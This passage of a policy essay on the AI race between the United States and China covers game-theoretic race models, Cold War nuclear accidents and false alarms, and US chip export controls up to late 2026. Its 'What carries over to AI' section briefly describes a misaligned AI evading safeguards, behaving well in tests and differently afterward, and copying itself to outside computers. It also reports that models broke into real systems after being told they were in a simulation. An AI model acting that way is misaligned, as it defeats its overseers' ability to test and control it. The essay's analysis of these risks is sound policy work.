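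Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also at RAND, derive a similar turning point in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In their model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gains *A* and the other gains a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Any acceleration reduces each country's expected gain by *c*, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe. A country benefits from accelerating alone when (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*.

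With made-up figures of *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, accelerating alone brings an extra 0.3 × 80 = 24 before the shared cost.

| Shared cost of acceleration | Both hold back | One accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 each | 74 for the faster country, 26 for the slower | 50 each |
| 40 | 60 each | 44 for the faster country, −4 for the slower | 20 each |

At a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so they end up with 50 each instead of the 60 each they would get if both held back. At a cost of 40, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate, because it gets 20 by accelerating and −4 by holding back. The problem is then mistrust rather than temptation, and verifying that each side is holding back can help to solve it.

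Security measures can move countries between the two rows. If Washington convinces Beijing that the winner will gain 160 instead of 100, the reward for accelerating alone rises from 24 to 42, and the dilemma returns even at a shared cost of 40. A believable promise to share the benefits of AGI raises *B* and has the opposite effect.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. At a shared cost of 10, accelerating alone gains 14 more than it costs. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, holding back together needs to earn only about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would, compared with 14 more if the chance is 50%. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI still looks distant.

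### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to defeat the case for racing on its own terms. They grant two assumptions to its supporters. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome a nuclear-armed opponent, and states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They then argue that a state which accepts both assumptions should fear three consequences of racing:

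- **War.** Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack data centers or chip factories before it finished. They would refrain only if they didn't understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret or if they expected to win. A rival that doesn't understand isn't racing, data centers on that scale are hard to hide, and a race that both sides expect to win is too close to leave time for safety.
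- **Loss of control.** A decisive advantage requires capabilities to rise extremely fast, which leaves the least time to develop methods of control. A system that can defeat armies is also the most dangerous kind to lose control of.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system would gain the same advantage over their own fellow citizens, so a democracy might win the race and stop being one.

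Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back whenever it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is more than one in nine. They therefore believe that verification can work even if it is far from perfect.

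The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff is 9, a state needs to be more than 50% confident in its rival. If it is more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of confidence is enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much the same dangers, but their payoffs are 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, racing is still better whatever the rival does. They oppose racing because a country's own choice influences whether its rival races, an effect that the payoffs leave out. They also leave out the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory, which would weaken the case for racing further.

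In a hypothetical case in *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore races, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one. If inspections brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, holding back would be safer. Holding back would also be safer if racing carried a 15% chance of war as well, because the total risk of racing would then be about 24%.

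Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the first superintelligence must bring victory. They warn that a rival could overtake the country that started the race, that the race could cause a war and that humanity could lose control of AI. They are less sure about war than Katzke and Futerman. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that seems harmless, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack becomes more likely if a rival's AI is visibly improving itself. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, is also skeptical of a proposal to keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, because the threat isn't credible.

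These doubts weaken the part of the argument about war, but not the part about loss of control, which doesn't depend on a hostile reaction from anyone. They also weaken the hope of cooperation. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction won't start a war over it, but they also won't see a shared danger that makes restraint worthwhile. Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than technical checks. The checks may also become less effective, because they work best while superintelligence requires enormous, visible data centers, and better algorithms could remove that requirement.

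The argument is a strong reply to people who want to race because superintelligence would decide everything, since the same belief makes an accident or a war far worse. It is much weaker as a prediction that China and the United States will cooperate. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country share any better way it finds to align AI. This step depends less on trust, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI.

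### The case for moving faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her chapter of the 2025 collection that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. Each may mistake a defensive step for an offensive one and respond in kind, and a state that fears falling behind may attack early. Faster development would shorten this period, provided that governments could watch one another's progress through published tests and the amount of compute in use.

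Kreps also expects AGI itself to calm crises. She describes it as a forecasting tool that could show leaders how an opponent would interpret a blockade or where sanctions might lead. Governments and companies could each build their own systems and agree on common ways to test them. She accepts that a state may put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secretive, and that errors in such systems could escalate a crisis.

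Much of the benefit in this argument comes from openness, which doesn't require speed. A slow race in which everyone can see everyone else's progress would also reduce misunderstandings. Speed only shortens the wait, so its value depends on how long the wait would otherwise be. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage, in the same collection, predicts that computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, going faster would shorten the wait only a little and take little time away from safety work.

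The collection's editors point out that haste may also destroy the openness Kreps relies on, if competition makes companies and governments more secretive. The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu suggest that even with full openness, two rivals may cut safety work further if they discover they are about equally advanced.

Her argument is mainly about states misreading each other, so it belongs to the rivalry future. The technical failures she discusses are occasional errors and opaque, half-finished systems. She doesn't consider an AGI that pursues its own goals, which could mislead both sides in a crisis if they used it for forecasting. Faster development might therefore lower the risk of war between countries while raising the risk of losing control.

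### What these models cannot show

The researchers chose the payoffs in these models, which no one has measured, and the conclusions follow from those choices. Katzke and Futerman recommend mutual restraint because they gave a low value to racing alone, so a reader who disagrees with that value has no reason to accept the recommendation. The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked past races to illustrate their model, and they judge how decisive a race was partly by how confident officials sounded at the time.

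The RAND models also treat each country as a single player, although companies make many of the decisions about safety. Abraham and colleagues list other simplifications in their own work, which assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards, that exactly one of them builds AGI, and that speed always makes AGI more dangerous. In practice, a latecomer might gain by learning from the leader's mistakes. A small accident due to haste might also cause a public backlash that slows the country that hurried.

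The models barely cover scrutiny, the placement of AI in dangerous settings, or whether a measure can be undone, so a planner who relied on them alone would miss most of what mattered in the Hugging Face attack. They are more useful for identifying which facts a disagreement depends on. Two officials who disagree about a measure can check how the rival's spending changed after similar steps, and whether any law or contract commits developers to use extra time for safety.

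## Nuclear measures that deterred the Soviet Union and raised accident risk

The payoffs in race models are assumptions, but the Cold War provides real examples of security measures that worked against a rival and also endangered the country that adopted them. American planners had good reason to fear a Soviet surprise attack, but several of their precautions against one made accidents with their own weapons more likely. Much of the evidence stayed classified for decades, until researchers such as those at the National Security Archive at George Washington University pressed for its release.

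All of these measures ran into a conflict that weapons designers call "always/never". To deter an enemy, nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, but to be safe they must never go off otherwise. A bomb kept in pieces in a guarded store is very unlikely to explode by accident, but an enemy may destroy it before anyone can assemble it. A bomb aboard a flying aircraft will survive a surprise attack, but the aircraft may crash.

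### Armed bombers in the air

In the 1950s the Pentagon feared that a surprise attack could destroy much of the American bomber force on the ground. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and later the land-based missiles, responded by keeping armed bombers in the air 24 hours a day, a practice called airborne alert. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, puts the number at up to a dozen bombers. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, created the best-known program, Operation Chrome Dome.

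A new bomb design made these flights more dangerous. With earlier bombs, crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule until they armed the weapon. From the late 1950s, "sealed-pit" bombs carried it inside permanently. They were ready for immediate use, but a crash could now set off the conventional explosives and scatter plutonium, as the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission warned in 1958. The military was more confident, and a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero".

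In 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes an analysis by Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. As the aircraft came apart, lanyards pulled out the first bomb's safety pins, and the arming sequence began as if the crew had released the bomb on purpose. One switch, still set to "safe", prevented the explosion. The crash turned the second bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts the bomb needed to detonate. General Power had proposed removing the lanyards two years earlier, for operational reasons.

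In January 1966 a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its refueling tanker over the Spanish village of Palomares. Seven crew members died, conventional explosives in some of the bombs detonated and spread plutonium over the area, and one bomb was lost in the Mediterranean for months. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* reports that the Air Force's cleanup crew numbered more than 1,600 and that the service had 25 nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1968.

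That same year, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed cutting the flights. New radars could warn of an attack, missiles had made the bombers redundant, and the change would save $123 million a year. SAC and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, and the two sides settled on four bombers a day. According to doc.surf, SAC assigned one of the four to watch the radar station at Thule, Greenland, and didn't tell civilian authorities because it believed they had no "need to know". If the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. On January 21, 1968, the bomber on this patrol crashed on the sea ice near the base. One crew member died and all four bombs broke up. The Pentagon ended the armed flights the next day.

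The Thule patrol was itself a precaution against misunderstanding, since its crew was meant to tell SAC why the radar station had gone silent if it ever did. But if the bomber had hit the station, SAC would have lost both at once. Sandia's researchers had warned in 1959 that an accident "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war".

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) finds no sign that Soviet bombers, unlike American ones, ever patrolled with nuclear weapons. Soviet planners expected a crisis to come before any war and give them time to load the aircraft. The Soviet Union therefore had no bomber accident like the one at Palomares, but its submarines did patrol constantly, and three of them sank with 25 nuclear weapons aboard.

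This comparison adds an option that the regret table was missing. Armed patrols may have been the best choice in 1961, when many American bombers were vulnerable and missiles were few. By 1966, if McNamara was right, the patrols added little against the Soviet Union and were still just as dangerous. SAC defended the patrols until the second crash.

### Launching on a warning

Land-based missiles raised the same fear of a surprise attack but left less time to respond, because a Soviet missile could reach the United States in about 30 minutes. Launch on warning means firing one's own missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. Harold Brown argued in 1970 that this policy could make an attack on American missile fields "relatively risky and unattractive". While he was President Carter's defense secretary, a version called launch under attack entered the nuclear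 war plan.

Officials had objected to launching on warning from the start (National Security Archive, 2019). A planning study from around 1960 pointed out that a president can recall bombers but not missiles. McNamara reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure enough would survive. In 1979 William Odom, a military aide in the White House, wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the retaliation would hit empty Soviet silos.

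In a memo of October 3, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described a recent 4 a.m. call about a submarine-launched missile apparently heading for the waters off Oregon. He found it "very chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles on the way. Software that simulated an attack had somehow reached the live display. Ten fighters took off, as did President Carter's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter of "a tremendous danger", and the United States replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) also includes a memo by Marshall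 Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, who thought such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and officials had become complacent about them.

The next serious failure came from a safety check. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to confirm that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip began replacing some zeros with twos. SAC's screens showed two missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Duty officers dismissed the warning within minutes because the satellites and radars had detected nothing and the command posts were seeing different numbers.

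Three days later, engineers recreated the setup to find the fault. The false warning returned, and the bomber crews started their engines again. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter, engineers had changed the program after June 3 to catch a repeat, but the change did not immediately identify the error. NORAD then changed the format of the test messages and installed a display that let its staff see its outgoing messages for the first time.

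Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alarms of June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) records 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings in the 18 months to that June, nearly seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats. The senators concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because trained people had checked the machines' warnings and correctly judged that there was no attack. They were less sure that the same people would recognize a real attack if it began amid faulty data.

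On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, and investigators later found that software had misread difficult lighting. Many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig praises his judgment but considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". Soviet planners had rejected launch on warning in the late 1960s. At most, an alarm could have led Soviet leaders to issue a preliminary command that opened the channels for a launch order. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch. The alarm was serious, but these procedures left plenty of time to discover the mistake.

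### Authority for commanders

An enemy could also prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting communications with the forces. Eisenhower therefore authorized commanders to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies without asking him first. For instance, top commanders could respond if Soviet missiles were on their way and nobody could reach the president. He signed an authorization in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions in late 1959. Declassified notes published by the National Security Archive show that he worried about this authority passing further down the chain of command, to officers such as the commander of an army in Europe.

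No commander is known to have misused this authority. The danger came from combining it with other measures. A commander who lost contact with Washington during a false alarm would have had to decide alone whether the alarm was real. The instructions were in force during the confrontations of the early 1960s, but the first documents became public only in 1998. A secret instruction does little for deterrence, because an enemy who doesn't know about it has no reason to expect retaliation after killing the president.

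The Soviet Union addressed the same problem with Perimeter, a system of rockets that could transmit launch orders directly to missile silos. A reserve command post could use it only after the leadership had issued the preliminary command, nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and the post had lost contact with the leaders. Some Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode, but Podvig finds that it lacked support and that the system never ran that way. Perimeter gave a few officers great power, but it also gave the leaders less reason to hurry, since retaliation did not depend on their survival.

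### Coded locks and the eight zeros

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. It protects against thieves, rogue officers and panicked crews. Many officers disliked such locks because they added another way for a weapon to fail in a war. An attack might kill the people who held the codes or cut the lines used to send them, leaving crews unable to fire their missiles. General Power wrote in 1959 that safety needed a "point of balance" with reliability and quick reaction.

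The Minuteman missile, the backbone of the American land-based force, is the most disputed case. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, asked former secretary McNamara about its locks in 2004. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair 2004) describes McNamara as confident in his answer, but reports that the unlock code was eight zeros until 1977 and that every launch crew knew it. The Air Force denied this to Congress, stating that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman.

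Blair (2015) replied with extracts from the technical manuals. In the 1973 manual, the code switches are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist of the time had no step for entering another code, which suggests that the zeros were not just a resting position that crews changed before a launch. The checklist of March 1978 does have such a step. SAC's historians wrote in 1978 that the change required "removing the launch enable code" from the control centers. The documents support Blair's main point, that crews did not need a code from outside. They are strong but not conclusive evidence that the zeros themselves unlocked the missiles. A launch still required two officers to turn their keys.

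SAC made the change to save money by employing fewer crews, not because of the risk of an unauthorized launch. Each crew would be on duty more often, so SAC planned to give the officers some relief by letting one of the two sleep during a shift. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other, so SAC needed a real lock to replace it.

### Secrecy that kept accident data from safety engineers

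Like McNamara with the locks, other senior officials were sometimes confident about nuclear weapons while missing important facts about them. In 1958 Eisenhower and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs reassured the British prime minister about the safety of American bombs without knowing that the sealed-pit design was about to enter the arsenal.

The engineers responsible for safety also had trouble getting the facts. In 1959 Carl Carlson, a young physicist at Sandia, had to collect accident data from armed services that were reluctant to provide it. He recommended that the Pentagon report every accident and incident to the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for designing the warheads. The National Security Archive could not establish whether the Pentagon ever set up such reporting. Officers had a reason to keep accidents quiet. Carlson's study warned that the public and diplomatic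 reaction to an accidental nuclear explosion could lead to "disastrous curtailment of military readiness".

After Palomares and Thule, the government set a standard that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, across an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more, should be no more than one in a million per year. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts found that they could not calculate whether the existing weapons met it, because nobody could predict how some would behave in a fire or crash. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvements would be enough, since no accidental explosion had happened. Sandia's experts disagreed and named four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four weapons were still a concern when Sandia's historian finished his review in 1986.

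Soviet secrecy was worse. Podvig finds almost no documents on Soviet accidents and no systematic analysis of them, so it is impossible to know whether officers there learned anything from each other's mistakes.

### Sagan's test of two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used these records to test two theories about dangerous technology. High reliability theory holds that organizations can run hazardous systems almost without accidents if leaders put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. Normal accidents theory, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that some systems will fail however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in unforeseen ways, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Backups may make these systems less safe by adding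 complexity and hiding faults.

There had been no accidental nuclear war, which fits both theories, so Sagan looked at what each predicts about close calls. If the optimists were right, the archives should contain few close calls, with signs of learning after each. If Perrow was right, they should contain repeated close calls, some of them caused by safety devices, and officials who blamed individuals or parts instead of the system. Nuclear command was a favorable case for the optimists because SAC had money, strict discipline and a strong incentive to avoid accidents.

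Sagan found a long series of close calls that few outsiders had known about. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. A few days later, radar operators reported a missile launched from Cuba toward Florida because a satellite had come into view while they were running a test tape.

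Test data again entered live warning systems at a Soviet radar site in 1978 and at NORAD in 1979. In the Soviet case, a commander who wanted to impress a visiting party official ran a training program without telling his superiors, and the General Staff received a warning of a Chinese attack. These repeated errors are strong evidence that organizations do not reliably learn. The Thule patrol and NORAD's test messages also fit Perrow's warning about backups.

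The journalist Eric Schlosser later told many of these stories in *Command and Control* (2013). His main case is a 1980 accident at Damascus, Arkansas, where a technician dropped a socket that pierced the fuel tank of a Titan II missile. Hours later the missile exploded in its silo, killing an airman and throwing out the warhead, which did not detonate. Sagan reviewed the book in *On the Brink* and concluded that no nuclear policy requires keeping more than a thousand weapons on hair-trigger alert.

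### The case for the nuclear planners

Deterrence may be the reason the Soviet Union and the United States never fought a nuclear war. If airborne alert or launch on warning deterred even one Soviet attack, it prevented far more harm than the accidents caused. Nobody can test what would have happened without these measures. But their supporters have to show that the measures added to the deterrence that submarines and protected missiles already provided, and the Soviet Union did not attack after the armed patrols ended in 1968.

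No accident caused a nuclear explosion either, which is evidence that the safety devices worked, though weaker evidence than it seems. If each of the Air Force's 25 accidents had carried a 5% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been a 28% chance that none of them caused one. Some of those accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, because they involved older bombs whose nuclear material was stored separately.

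Other critics think that writers exaggerate the close calls. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* uses the Hart and Goldwater findings to argue against the claim that false alarms nearly led to war. The findings do count against the most dramatic versions of that claim, since officers on June 3 had independent sensors and enough time to consult them. Sagan replies that the outcome depended on circumstances. A false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a severe crisis might have led nervous officers to launch the bombers or do something worse. Both sides credit human judgment, but Sagan doubts that it will always be available in time.

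### What carries over to AI

The Cold War cases suggest that measures that seem no-regret can carry risks of their own. Each measure had a sound purpose in the rivalry with the Soviet Union, but officials who looked only at the rival found it hard to see the danger of accidents at home. In several cases, a safer option offered much of the same protection. Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry.

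The record also suggests that AI measures need to preserve the conditions that let false alarms end safely, which were that people had a second source of information, enough time and the authority to say no. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) identifies one difficulty in replacing such people with AI, since nobody normally knows how an AI system reaches its conclusions. Confusing tests with reality also remains a problem. In 1979 NORAD's staff had to work out that what they were seeing was a simulation. In 2026 Anthropic's models broke into real organizations' systems after being told that they were in a simulation.

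Nuclear weapons may still limit what a rival can gain through AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy or block all of an opponent's nuclear weapons, since the opponent can use decoys, move its forces and disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI still can't be safely invaded, and it loses less by holding back in a rivalry future than supporters of racing assume. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders may believe otherwise and act on that belief.

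Arms control transfers less well to AI. Nuclear weapons programs need distinctive facilities that inspectors can recognize. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the collection that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets.

The most important difference is that a warhead has no goals, so it doesn't try to get around its coded lock. The bombs at Goldsboro came close to exploding because of chance failures, and engineers could reduce the odds by adding independent switches. A misaligned AI system may look for ways around each safeguard, or behave well in tests and differently afterward, so its safeguards can fail together and adding others helps less.

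People use AI systems every day, so failures can show up while they are still small, whereas nobody could learn much about nuclear war from the everyday handling of nuclear weapons. This advantage depends on developers reporting failures, which the armed services often did not do.

The effects of nuclear accidents, such as the crashes at Palomares and in Greenland, also stayed local. A design flaw could affect every warhead of the same type, but the military knew where those warheads were and could withdraw or modify them. An AI model's flaws exist in every copy, including any that a rival has stolen and the developer cannot withdraw. After Palomares, the Air Force knew it was looking for one missing bomb, but a developer whose model had copied itself to outside computers might not know how many copies to look for.

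## Chip export controls

Chip export controls are the main tool the United States uses to lengthen its lead over China. A company needs a license to ship the most advanced AI chips to certain countries, and the government can refuse it. The Institute for Progress includes tighter controls among its measures for extending the American lead. They look like a no-regret measure because they slow a rival without restricting American laboratories and, unlike the armed bomber patrols of the 1960s, can't cause an accident by themselves. Whether they also reduce the risk of a country losing control of its own AI depends on how developers in both countries respond.

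### From the first controls to the H200 sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues export licenses, released its main rule on AI chips on October 7, 2022. The rule covered advanced chips, the equipment that makes them, and goods bound for supercomputers and chip factories. BIS has tightened and loosened the controls several times since.

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to extend chip export licensing to the whole world, with countries sorted into tiers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

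President Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, he said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI, to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change for months. Until then BIS had started from a presumption of denial, so an application for such a chip would normally fail. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS began in January to judge applications for the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, on several conditions:

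- The exporter certifies that American customers will not have to wait longer for their own chips.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau total no more than 50% of the shipments of that chip to users in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory tests each shipment, usually by sampling, to confirm what the chips can do.
- The buyer screens the people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter lists those from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

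These conditions protect American supply and keep China's purchases below America's. None of them concerns how safely the buyers would train their models.

The sales were short-lived. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the shipments had stopped but did not explain why.

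### The November 2026 rule on renting and diversion

The earlier controls applied mainly to the sale and shipment of chips, so Chinese developers could still rent time on American chips in other countries' data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this practice. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

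The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The H200 rule covered chips that score below 21,000, so about 570 chips at that ceiling would reach the threshold. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), data centers count together if their owners have linked them to work as one. The rule also applies when a data center takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

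The rule also targets diversion, the resale or transfer of chips to places where the exporter could not have sent them. It requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these five countries if the exporter reports the transactions. Another change makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have foreign factories produce advanced chips for them. Systems that recommend products or social media posts remain exempt from the remote-access requirement because BIS considers them less dangerous.

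The rule's stated purpose is to keep American computing power from helping foreign militaries and intelligence services. BIS's examples of the dangers include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. All of these come from a hostile state using AI that works as intended, so the rule addresses a future of rivalry between states, and any effect on the risk of misalignment is a by-product.

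While tightening the controls on chips, BIS formally repealed most of the Biden framework, including the control on exporting model weights. The repeal changed little in practice, because the government had never enforced the framework. But chip controls do much less to slow a rival that has copied the leader's weights, since that rival needs only enough chips to run the model, not to train it.

### What the Megaspeed affair revealed

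The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), Commerce investigators began examining the company in 2024 on suspicion that it was routing Nvidia chips to China. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Unnamed officials told the New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators that August and said a senior Commerce official had permitted the contact. The case later moved to the Justice Department.

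Leaks about a relationship between Huang and a Megaspeed executive made the matter public in November 2026, and Huang resigned. On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. Nvidia reinstated Huang the same day (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*).

Much of the story remains unproven. Evertiq reports that American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation, but Public Trust Tracker found on December 1 that neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had confirmed one and that no charges were public. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

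Even so, the affair reveals weaknesses in enforcement. The most basic is that a Chinese company can use chips that never enter China. A firm in Singapore can buy chips openly and rent them out, and until November 2026 the rules did not clearly forbid this. Morrison Foerster finds the government's account of whether earlier deals were legal "contestable". Smuggling also continues. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that Chinese universities on an American blacklist had obtained Nvidia chips.

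Enforcement is also slow. Commerce took about two years from the start of its inquiry to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, while developers release new models every few months.

The agency that enforces the controls can also come under pressure from the companies that profit from the sales. Commerce reportedly paused its inquiry after the call from Nvidia's lawyer, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy. The department then held up the Entity List decision for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed for it. The Treasury and the National Security Council ended up writing the November rule themselves, according to the first paragraph of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

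These weaknesses affect safety as well as competition with China, because anyone who wants to use the American lead as time for safety work has to know how long it is. If an unknown number of chips reaches Chinese developers, a laboratory could pause for six months of testing believing it is a year ahead when it is only four months ahead. Better enforcement is therefore useful even to planners who want looser controls. Rhodium Group regards ending smuggling and unregulated renting as a precondition for any coherent policy, including one that sells China more compute.

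### How much of a lead the controls buy

Rhodium Group estimated how two American policies would affect the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Under the transactional policy, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the largest American cloud companies. The ratio then falls from a peak of 7 in 2027 to 5 or 3 by 2030. Under strict enforcement, Washington ends smuggling, restricts renting and withdraws the H200 licenses. This doubles the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12, and by 2030 the ratio is 17 or 5.

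In both cases, the 2030 figure depends on how many AI chips China manages to make for itself.

| China's own chip output by 2030 | US advantage under the transactional policy | US advantage under strict enforcement | Extra time strict enforcement buys, if Chinese compute doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 times | 17 times | about 21 months |
| Strong | 3 times | 5 times | about 9 months |

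The last column roughly converts Rhodium's ratios into time. If a rival's compute doubles every year, cutting it in half sets the rival back one year. If its compute quadruples every year, the same cut sets it back only six months. Faster growth in AI spending therefore shortens the lead that a given advantage in chips provides.

In every row, strict enforcement gives a larger lead. But critics of the controls argue that enforcement would cause China to build its own chips faster. If they are right, the fair comparison is diagonal, between the transactional policy with weak Chinese output and strict enforcement with strong output. Both give an advantage of 5 times, so strict enforcement would not have increased the lead by 2030.

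In a less extreme case, the chance of strong Chinese output is 20% under the transactional policy and 80% under enforcement. The average advantage in 2030 is then 4.6 times under the transactional policy and 7.4 times under enforcement. On Rhodium's figures, Chinese self-reliance can greatly reduce the benefit of controls, but can't turn it into a loss before 2030. A loss could still come later, once China had a chip industry that American licenses couldn't affect.

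Rhodium predicts a "muddled path" between the two policies, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and the influence of its technology advisers rises and falls. Such a path may combine the disadvantages of both. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Washington approved H200 sales, set conditions for them and then restricted renting, while Nvidia started and stopped shipping. Chinese companies that had planned around the H200 now have to revise those plans, and they have good reason not to depend on American chips again, whatever Washington offers.

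The ratio is also a poor guide to how much compute any single laboratory has. Much of the compute in the United States runs ordinary services, and it is split among competing companies. If five American firms shared a 12-fold advantage equally, each would have 2.4 times as much compute as all Chinese firms combined. With a 3-fold advantage, each would have only 0.6 times as much. China's compute is split among companies too, but its government could pool it if it wanted to.

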